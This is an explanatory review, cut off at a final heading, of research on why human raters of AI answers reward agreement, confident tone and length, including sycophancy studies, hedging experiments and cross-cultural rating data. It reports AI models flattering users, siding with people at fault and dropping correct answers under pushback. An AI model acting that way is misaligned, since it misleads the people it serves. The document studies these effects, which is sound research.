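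Suppose a rater is 95% sure, correctly, that searing does not seal in the juices. The rater thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be reliable, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, and right 50% of the time. The chatbot then says that searing does seal them in. Given the rater's beliefs, a reliable chatbot would say this only 14% of the time:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

A guessing chatbot would disagree with the rater 50% of the time, and a reliable one would disagree 14% of the time. If the chatbot disagrees, the rater should therefore lower the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.50), or about 22%. If it agrees, the rater should raise the chance to about 63%. So the rater has good reason to put more trust in a chatbot that agrees with them.

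However, the same calculation applies to a rater who is 95% sure of the myth. This rater should conclude that a chatbot that corrects them is probably guessing. The company still gets a wrong rating, because the rater reasoned well from a false belief. Whether raters' beliefs are true therefore matters more for training a chatbot than whether raters are rational.

The Bayesian argument also doesn't justify becoming more certain of a view because of evidence against it. In the example, the rater starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that searing seals in the juices. The chatbot's surprising statement that it does should raise that to about 11%, even as it lowers the rater's opinion of the chatbot. It should lower the probability only if the rater thinks the chatbot is wrong more often than right. Most people don't seem to become more certain in response to opposing evidence, judging by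 Guess and Coppock's experiments.

People may doubt a study because its result is surprising, but they can't justifiably treat the weakness they expected to find as new evidence for their own view, because that counts the same belief twice.

Finally, judging whether a conclusion is true is different from judging how well the evidence supports it. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told 112 participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Participants' beliefs still shifted their ratings by up to 1.2 points on a six-point scale, while ratings of good and self-contradictory arguments differed by 0.68 points. Someone's politics might justify accepting one conclusion over another, but not thinking that the same sentences support it better in a different order.

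### Which beliefs do raters share?

A preference for agreement pushes raters with different beliefs towards different answers, so the result depends on who the raters are, whereas a preference for long or confident answers would push most raters towards the same answer.

In Greitemeyer's data, believers rated the study that found an effect 1.50 points higher than the other, and sceptics rated it 0.79 points lower. If 80% of a group were believers, its average rating would favour that study by about 1.0 point. If only 20% were, it would favour the other study by about 0.3. Two companies could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers, even if all their raters shared the habit of favouring answers they agree with.

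A company can reduce this problem on a divisive political question by recruiting people from both sides. That won't work for a misconception that nearly everyone holds, because there is hardly anyone on the other side to recruit.

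## Do these preferences show up when people rate AI answers?

People rate an AI's reply more highly when it takes their side in their own quarrel. Paid raters judging answers to a stranger's question also prefer agreement with the asker, but only slightly, and they usually choose a well-explained correction over an answer that confirms a mistake. Raters tend to miss errors in assertive-sounding answers and give lower ratings to hedged ones, although hedged answers also tend to be wrong more often.

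It matters whether the rater also asked the question. If Dana has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot who was right, a reply that takes her side flatters her, but not a contractor who rates it. Some rating projects make this distinction less clear by asking contractors to imagine they sent the question themselves.

### Which answers do paid raters choose?

The early evidence on agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team at Anthropic. The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of the company's preference datasets and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features alone. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of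 new pairs, roughly as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted a win, and an authoritative tone came next in the main analysis. Truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six points, from 50% to 56%. Two features with effects that large would raise the predicted chance to about 62%. The exact ranking changed when the researchers varied details of the analysis.

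Raters may have preferred answers that agreed with users simply because users are often right, and an answer that matches a true belief is usually better. The analysis accounts for truthfulness, but it relies on GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 could have made the same mistakes as the raters.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. A user stated each belief and asked for a comment, and crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to pick the best. Five people judged each pair. None had asked the question or had internet access.

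The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. Flattery can't explain this, since the agreeing answer flattered someone else. The test doesn't show whether some raters believed the misconception themselves and favored the answer that matched it, as the experiments on prior belief would predict, or found the false answer well argued.

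It also provides little evidence about an answer as brief as B in the steak example, because the crowdworkers only saw corrections that gave reasons. The researchers did show shorter corrections, along the lines of "that doesn't seem right to me", to the reward model used to train Claude 2, and it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. But a bare contradiction isn't much of an answer, so this result may not reflect a preference for flattery either.

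### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put people in Dana's position. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly. Eleven AI models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

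The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, registering the analyses beforehand. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes like those on the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows the team's estimates of how many points agreement added on scales from 1 to 7.

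| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the source's ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Would ask it again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |

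People rated the agreeing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the AI 6 to 9% more. Those who received agreeing replies were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other participants.

If the forum's verdict was fair, the higher ratings in the imagined disputes look like a mistake. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who liked the agreeing chatbot may have deserved its support.

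The effect was smaller when the behaviour was really the participants' own than when they imagined the dispute, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly enjoy being told that they behaved well. The comparison is rough, because a live chat differs from a single written reply in many ways, but it suggests that people don't need a personal stake to favour a reply that takes "their" side. This matters because paid raters who imagine being the user are doing much the same job as the participants who imagined the dispute.

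Agreement often comes with a friendly tone, so the first experiment varied the two independently. Half the replies were warm and human-like, and the other half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had little effect on the ratings, except that agreement raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the tone was warm. In the second experiment, everyone read AI-written text, but half believed that a person had written it. Those who believed this gave higher ratings, by 0.64 points for quality, and agreement raised the ratings in both groups.

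Cheng and colleagues also tested whether some types of people were immune to the effect of agreement. Gender, agreeableness and experience with AI were related to how highly people rated the replies in general, but no trait significantly changed the effect of agreement on ratings. This is some evidence that the preference is widely shared, but an experiment of this size can miss sizeable differences between people. In the live chats, the estimated effect on quality ratings was 0.46 points, give or take 0.2. If the true effect were 0.6 for half the participants and 0.3 for the other half, comparing the halves would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

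The team lists other limits. All the participants were in the United States and used English, and the forum's verdicts may reflect one community's norms. The experiments had no neutral reply, and when the researchers tried one, people often read it as approval. The results therefore can't show whether participants rewarded agreement or penalized disapproval. Each participant rated only one kind of reply, whereas a paid rater usually sees two side by side, and a sharp contrast between them might make the flattery easier to spot.

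### The exchange in *Science*

In a letter to *Science*, which published the experiments, Shaoshuai Meng (*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, 2026) accepts that they show a causal effect and describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. Meng's main objection, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that chatbots were compared with highly rated comments from strangers, which may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in ordinary life, where they flatter too. Meng adds that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and put people off.

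In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right standard of comparison depends on whether people want an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and that users often want several of these from one chatbot. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users expect an AI to be neutral. The result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead of the forum's. They leave open how a friend's advice would compare.

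The objection concerns whether AI models are more sycophantic than people, and has little bearing on how people rate the models. In the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one reply or the other, and the comparison did not involve a human baseline. If friends do flatter as much as chatbots, that would, if anything, suggest that people's preference for agreement predates AI.

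### Political arguments

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in conversations about politics. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants, and Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, a second with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A comparison group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

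People preferred the affirming chatbots to the challenging ones and chose to talk to them. They also saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. We would expect this from the experiments on prior belief.

The third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts, which agreement usually combines. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the question, while others validated or disagreed with the participant without giving any facts. Validation mostly explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts mostly explained how far their opinions hardened. Raters who judge whether they like an answer may therefore be responding to something different from raters who judge whether they believe it.

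In all these studies, the disagreeing chatbot was told to disapprove or challenge. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four milder versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two were told to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other, and the fourth had no special instructions. Two hundred Americans each discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions.

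On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version gave the correct answer in the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Participants in the discussions never saw this test, so they weren't knowingly favoring a less accurate version.

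Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. This fits the idea that people penalise disagreement more than they reward praise. However, the ordinary version already agreed with users on most questions and scored above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction and trust, which left little room for improvement. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone. The experiment with warm and neutral replies suggests that tone isn't the only factor, at least for personal conflicts.

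People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones, with an effect size of 2.32, which means the flattering chatbot would get the higher score about 95 times in 100. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the agreeing AI "objective", "fair" or "honest" when they described it in their own words. Users who recognise flattery also differ in whether they like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in about 9% of the online discussions it examined, while other users said the validation had helped them.

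### Users and paid raters in the same analysis

Users talking about their own lives and opinions therefore favour agreement fairly consistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by a team at Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), analyses three preference datasets and allows a closer comparison with paid raters. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma's team used, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four answers at a time.

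An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and judged whether the claim was valid. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time on test items. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
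|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters had a small preference for the more agreeable answer. Excluding the many comparisons where both answers were equally agreeable, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found only small differences between preferred and rejected answers in four datasets.

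Part of the preference for agreement is also reasonable. The preference is substantial when the user's factual claim is valid, and a good answer should agree in those cases. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent preference for agreement in the earlier analysis of 15,000 pairs was a preference for correct answers.

The case in the bottom row resembles Dana's quarrel if she was in the wrong. Chatbot Arena's users, judging answers to their own questions, strongly preferred answers that backed them. Crowdworkers playing the user had barely any such preference, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred correction. On this evidence, the large effects that Cheng's and Rathje's teams found among users may not carry over to contractors, even those told to put themselves in the user's place.

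The datasets are hard to compare because they contain different questions and answers from different models. Some of these cells may also hold little more than 100 comparisons, in which case chance alone could move a figure by about 14 points either way. As the user's claim became more consequential, the preference for agreement roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Whatever preferences raters already have, the result depends heavily on whose question they judge and how the project frames the choice.

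### Errors that an assertive tone conceals

Confidence may change what raters notice as well as what they like. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to judge AI answers to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, based on how happy they would be with it if they had sent the request. Another group checked each answer for a list of errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

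In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Because these instructions could change how many mistakes the models actually made, they also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
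|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers were the most accurate according to the raters, but the least accurate according to the researchers' own checks. Raters marked errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did in the authoritative answers, and more than half as often in the cautious ones. The confidence heuristic predicts this pattern when people don't check facts, but these raters had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Perhaps many didn't when an answer sounded sure, like the people who bought less feedback on confident advisers in the experiment with photographs.

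The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the authoritative answers may have contained more errors than the cautious ones just by chance. The difference between the raters' and researchers' judgments of the authoritative answers is much too large to be chance, but the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges.

Another result suggests how tone might have this effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different request. Raters marked these answers as less factual, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their rating of each quality. An assertive tone could work the same way, by improving that first impression.

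Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be because raters like assertiveness, or because good answers strike them as assertive. Telling a model to be cautious also changed the content of its answers. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and one model, asked for a recipe for sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain ordinary gin. A rater who marks that answer down is probably reacting to the missing recipe rather than the cautious tone.

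The same data are weak evidence at best that the other cues bias raters. Answers in complex language scored slightly higher, whereas a preference for easy reading would predict lower scores, but the researchers also counted fewer factual errors in them than in answers in simple language. Longer answers scored higher until they became repetitive, which agrees with the experiments on explanation length, although here the content could vary with the length.

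### Hedges lose, but certainty doesn't win

In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain text to text with expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain", and preferred both to hedged text. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report this in *Relying on the Unreliable*, which searched four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, which a simple preference for confidence would not explain.

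The differences are small. Raters preferred texts containing a hedge about 47% of the time and texts containing an expression of certainty about 48% of the time. The comparison also used existing texts, so hedged answers may have lost because they were worse, since a model that knows less may hedge more.

An experiment by the same team helps reconcile this with the findings on assertive answers. Twenty-five Americans saw questions about the capitals of obscure countries, along with the opening words of an AI's answer but not the answer itself. They decided whether to rely on the AI or look the capital up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time both when the opening expressed certainty and when it was a plain "The answer is". When the opening hedged, they chose to look the capital up about 90% of the time.

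So readers already take a plain statement as a confident one, and adding "I'm certain" doesn't make it sound more confident. Raters penalise expressions of doubt. The "authoritative" answers in the earlier experiment gave an impression of knowledge through the whole text, including its detail and vocabulary, and probably didn't succeed by repeating how sure they were. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, counted particular phrases. The two papers also measured different outcomes, one being missed errors and the other preferences for answers.

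Raters' penalty for doubt matches what Gaertig and Simmons found for human advisers, but the preference data show nothing like the extra reward for certainty that Price and Stone found.

Zhou's team also had people play 50 rounds in which they decided whether to rely on an AI and then learned whether that was the right choice. When the AI's wording matched its accuracy throughout, participants learned to use the wording almost perfectly. In another version, the AI gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. Participants did worse in those rounds, and in the last 30 they still chose correctly only about 86% of the time, even though the wording was now reliable. When the AI had instead given five correct answers in a hesitant tone, they chose correctly 98% of the time in the last 30 rounds. Each version had only 25 participants, but the result suggests that misplaced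 confidence harms later decisions more than misplaced doubt does. These participants were deciding whether to rely on answers, whereas the preference data came from people comparing texts.

### Is it reasonable to mark down a hedge?

That depends on how often hedged answers are wrong. In the models that Zhou's team tested in 2023, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers were right 32% of the time. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap on hard questions. When a model hedged unprompted, its answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without a hedge.

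Suppose a rater who knows nothing about a subject compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one, and exactly one of them is right. If errors in the two answers are independent, these figures imply that the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because models probably hedge more on hard questions, where the unhedged answer is also more likely to be wrong. Still, it is reasonable for a rater to lean against hedges, and some of the apparent bias in preference data may be good judgment.

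The bigger mistake is to trust an answer because it has no hedge. In the same test, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Wording as a whole was a poor guide to correctness. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it would favour the right one only about 56% of the time. If raters read every unhedged sentence as confident, as the experiment with capitals suggests, they will trust most of a model's errors.

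In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept what an AI partner had done on each turn of a joint task. When the researchers added hedges to only the turns where the AI was wrong, leaving the content unchanged, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. The hedges alone made people more sceptical, and in this case the scepticism was justified.

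In another condition, hedges were placed according to the AI's internal measure of uncertainty. This put them on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns dropped by about 16 points, but with so few turns this could be chance, and people became no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones. Answer B about the steak has the same problem as the 13 correct turns, because its "probably" hedges a true claim.

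## Do the effects hold outside Europe and North America?

Repeated statements also seem truer to people in India and the Philippines, including people who review online content for a living. There is much less evidence about length, confidence and agreement. Some of it concerns related behaviour, such as how much people follow advice. The rest comes from AI ratings by people in several countries, but these ratings seldom isolate the effect of a single cue.

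Even the evidence on repetition is geographically narrow. Of the 99 articles in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, 49 came from Europe, 47 from North America, one from Asia and one from South America. They listed none from Africa. All 181 studies in an earlier systematic map came from Western universities.

There is some reason to expect differences. Some psychologists think that people in many non-Western cultures pay more attention to context and to relationships between things. If so, they might rely less on whether they have come across a statement before when judging it.

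### Content moderators at work

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. Moderators decide whether posts should stay online and, like many raters, are paid to judge text against set criteria. This work could protect them from the effect of repetition if it makes them habitually ask whether a claim is true. But former moderators had told reporters that seeing conspiracy theories at work gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust.

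In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their working day. Each rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

The moderators rated repeated headlines 0.10 points more accurate than new ones on average. If we count every rating above the middle of the scale as "true", they judged 45.3% of the new headlines and 48.5% of the repeated ones true, a relative rise of 7.1%. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines about equally. Moderators still rated true headlines 0.66 points above false ones, so truth affected their ratings far more than repetition did.

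Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy, first on members of the public in both countries and then on 239 other moderators. When they first saw the headlines, about half of each sample rated how interesting they were, as before, and the rest rated how accurate they were. The table shows how many points repetition added to the later accuracy ratings of false headlines.

| Sample | People | After rating interest | After rating accuracy |
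|---|---|---|---|
| Public, India | 997 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | 1,184 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators | 239 | 0.09 | about −0.06 |

The effect disappeared in all three samples when participants judged each headline's accuracy on first seeing it. In the Philippines, these participants believed repeated false headlines slightly less than new ones. The similar drop in India could be due to chance. The mostly Western experiments in the meta-analysis showed much the same pattern.

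The result for the second group of moderators is the least certain. For false headlines, the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.18. For true and false headlines together, the estimate is 0.06, with an interval that includes zero. But the researchers registered all the experiments in advance, and the estimates from the four samples are similar.

When the moderators rated how interesting claims were, repetition affected them about as much as it affected the public, so their experience evidently didn't lead them to judge accuracy unprompted. Raters may do better when their instructions ask which answer is more accurate, but that question comes too late to help with claims they have already heard elsewhere.

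No Western group rated the same headlines, so these experiments can't show whether the effect is larger or smaller in India than in the West. All the headlines also concerned the pandemic, which most people had already heard a lot about.

### Hearing a claim in one language and reading it in another

Many people rate AI answers in a language they learned at school. De keersmaecker, Unkelbach and Roets (2024), in *Truth-by-repetition across languages*, tested whether repetition also makes statements seem truer in a second language. In five experiments with 1,344 participants in Belgium, Spain, the United States and Mexico, the effect was as strong in a second language as in a first. It was also as strong when people encountered a statement in one language and judged it in another.

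A translated sentence looks and sounds different from the original, so the effect can't depend on recognising the same words. This supports explanations based on meaning, such as the theory that a repeated statement fits better with what people remember. It also means that claims a rater has heard in another language could influence their judgment. For example, someone who grew up hearing the searing myth in Spanish may find it more believable in an English answer.

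These experiments add little geographical range, however. Mexico is the only one of the four countries that psychologists don't usually count as Western, and it is in North America.

### Do hedges mean the same thing everywhere?

Zhou and colleagues, who found that Americans take a hedge as a warning, point out that people elsewhere might respond differently.

Speakers of different languages hedge at different rates. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier linguistics research which found that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers routinely use weaker ones, such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to sound more certain. The paper suggests that Japanese readers might therefore discount a hedge more than English readers do.

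An invented example shows why that would be sensible. Suppose statements are equally likely to be right or wrong, and speakers of one language hedge 20% of their correct statements and 40% of their wrong ones. Hearing a hedge should then lower a listener's estimate that a statement is right from 50% to 33%, and hearing no hedge should raise it to 57%. If speakers of another language hedge 80% of their correct statements and 90% of their wrong ones, a hedge should lower the estimate only to 47%, but the absence of a hedge is more informative and should raise it to 67%.

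Japanese and English-speaking listeners could both use the confidence heuristic and still react differently to the same words. If a chatbot hedged as rarely in Japanese as it does in English, it might sound unusually confident. Japanese raters could take this as a sign of knowledge or as bad manners.

The figures on hedging describe speakers and don't measure how much listeners reward confidence, so we can't infer from Japanese habits of speech that Japanese raters are immune to a confident tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* concludes that people trust overconfident models too much in more than one language.

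### Advice in China and Germany

Researchers have also compared how much people in different countries follow advice. People in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on harmony with others, might follow it more readily. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, knew of only one earlier published comparison, between students in France and Japan. The Japanese students followed advice more and were more likely to adopt it completely. But the questions included the dates of Marilyn Monroe's death and the Empire State Building's completion, and the Japanese students' first guesses were much less accurate. People rely more on advice when questions are hard, so difficulty rather than culture may explain the difference.

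Schultze and Chen therefore designed a task that needs no local knowledge. Students estimated the rainfall in 12 unnamed regions from three or six imperfect measurements. They then saw an adviser's estimate and how many measurements it was based on, and could revise their own estimate. All 149 German and 142 Chinese students saw the same numbers.

On average, the adviser had as much information as the student, so the best policy was to give both estimates equal weight. The Chinese students gave the advice a weight of 0.44 and the German students 0.37 (*d* of about 0.44). The Chinese students most often averaged the two estimates, while the German students most often ignored the advice.

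The groups also responded differently to the quality of the advice. Because every measurement was equally reliable, an estimate should count in proportion to the number of measurements behind it. The weight of the advice should therefore rise by about 17 percentage points when the adviser has six measurements instead of three. It rose by 9 points among the Germans and 5 among the Chinese students. The Germans also relied on advice slightly less when they had more measurements of their own, but the Chinese students showed no reliable change.

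Chinese students were more open to advice in general but responded less to a sign that it was good. If they reacted to a confident tone in the same way, the confidence heuristic would be weaker among them. This experiment is only weak evidence for that, because the adviser expressed no confidence and the students knew exactly how much information lay behind each estimate. Schultze and Chen also did not register their analysis in advance. The German students were about five years older on average, which could account for some of the difference.

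A meta-analysis that Schultze and Chen cite found no significant link between how individualist a country is and how much people there follow advice. They don't rule out an effect of culture, because the studies used different tasks and rewards, which could hide it. Comparing raters of AI answers across countries has the same problem. If raters in one country know more about the questions than raters in another, they will seem less impressed by tone, whatever their culture.

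### Trusting one's own judgment

In the agreement effect, people judge a source partly by whether it matches their own opinion. If people in some cultures trusted their own opinions less, they should give a source less credit for agreeing with them.

Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, asked 3,517 people in 12 countries how they would settle everyday dilemmas, such as whether to buy an orchard or a herd of animals. They could follow their gut feeling, think it through alone, take friends' advice or go with the most common advice from strangers. In every country, most people preferred to rely on themselves. In the first stage of the study, the share who did ranged from 69% in China to 87% in Slovakia. It was 72% in two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, where the team interviewed people in person.

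People in more interdependent cultures, who define themselves more through their relationships, were somewhat more open to advice. However, differences between samples accounted for only 3% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 20% for differences between individuals. On this measure, a person's country is a weak predictor of how they prefer to decide.

People in many places seem to prefer their own judgment, which is a starting point for an agreement effect. The Chinese and German students also gave their own estimates too much weight. But neither study tested whether people rate those who agree with them as more accurate or seek out sources that share their views. Someone who prefers to decide alone can still judge other people's arguments fairly.

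*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes that collectivist settings may encourage AI sycophancy because agreement there signals loyalty, while people in individualist settings are more alert to insincerity. This proposal is theoretical, and the best-known experiments on flattering chatbots, by Cheng and colleagues, can't test it because they included only American participants.

*CompanionSim* (2026) offers slightly more relevant evidence. People in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria rated AI models that sometimes behaved like companions. They rated the AI lower on all four measures, including trust and likability, when its behaviour included what the researchers call "invalidation". Responses to companion-like behaviour did not differ significantly between countries, but that test covered a whole group of behaviours, so it provides little evidence about invalidation alone.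 Dismissing what someone says is also harsher than politely disagreeing.

### A high score may not mean a strong preference

Overall ratings of the AI did differ by country. In *CompanionSim*, Nigerians gave the highest ratings, and Indians gave higher ratings than Americans and Britons. The Nigerians and Indians may have liked the AI more, or they may use the upper end of a scale more readily.

Differences in how raters use a scale can distort comparisons between scores from different raters, but they matter less when each rater compares the same two answers. Suppose a rater in Lagos scores two answers 6 and 5, and a rater in London scores them 4 and 3. Both prefer the first answer, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same preference from each. But if the rater in Lagos saw only the second answer and the rater in London saw only the first, the second would score higher,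 5 to 4, even though both raters would have preferred the first.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem because each person rated both repeated and new headlines. A general tendency to give high scores would raise both ratings equally.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own languages, then rated how human-like it seemed from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. India and Nigeria are again among the high scorers, so part of the gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales.

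Japan and South Korea are in the same group as the United States and Germany, so a simple division between East and West doesn't describe these results. A study that compared only Americans with Japanese people would have missed most of the variation.

### Ratings of AI answers from many countries

Two public datasets record what people from different countries prefer in AI answers. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, each participant held several conversations on topics they chose, many of them controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer with a slider.

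The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since the top ten models often changed order when Kirk and colleagues drew different random groups of 100 people. We also can't tell from a change in rank whether people responded to the tone, length or content of a model's answers.

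In PRISM, longer answers scored higher even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. Answers that contained numbered points or ended with a question also scored higher, while refusals scored lower. Together, the features the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

This result combines all the participants, so it could come mainly from those in Western countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, note that over 65% of PRISM's participants were white and over 40% came from Britain or the United States. All the participants spoke English. No one held the content of the answers fixed either, so the longer ones may have been more useful, even within 50 words.

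The second dataset, Community Alignment, contains about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Overall, annotators only slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, but we can't tell from this result whether annotators in Brazil and India differed from the rest.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the dataset, also surveyed 15,000 people chosen to represent the same five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). For each everyday request, participants picked one of four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle, but many leaned clearly one way or the other, so two Indians could easily differ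 more in the answers they wanted than an Indian and an Italian.

National differences are still large when we look at many opinions together. Using answers from a large international survey of values, Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Raters in Japan and Zimbabwe, two of those countries, would therefore often reward different answers even if both groups tended to reward answers that agreed with them.

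People in two countries may appear to share a preference only because the answers they rate don't differ on the points they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models write answers to everyday requests and looked at sets of four answers from the same model. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

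### Does background predict taste in tone?

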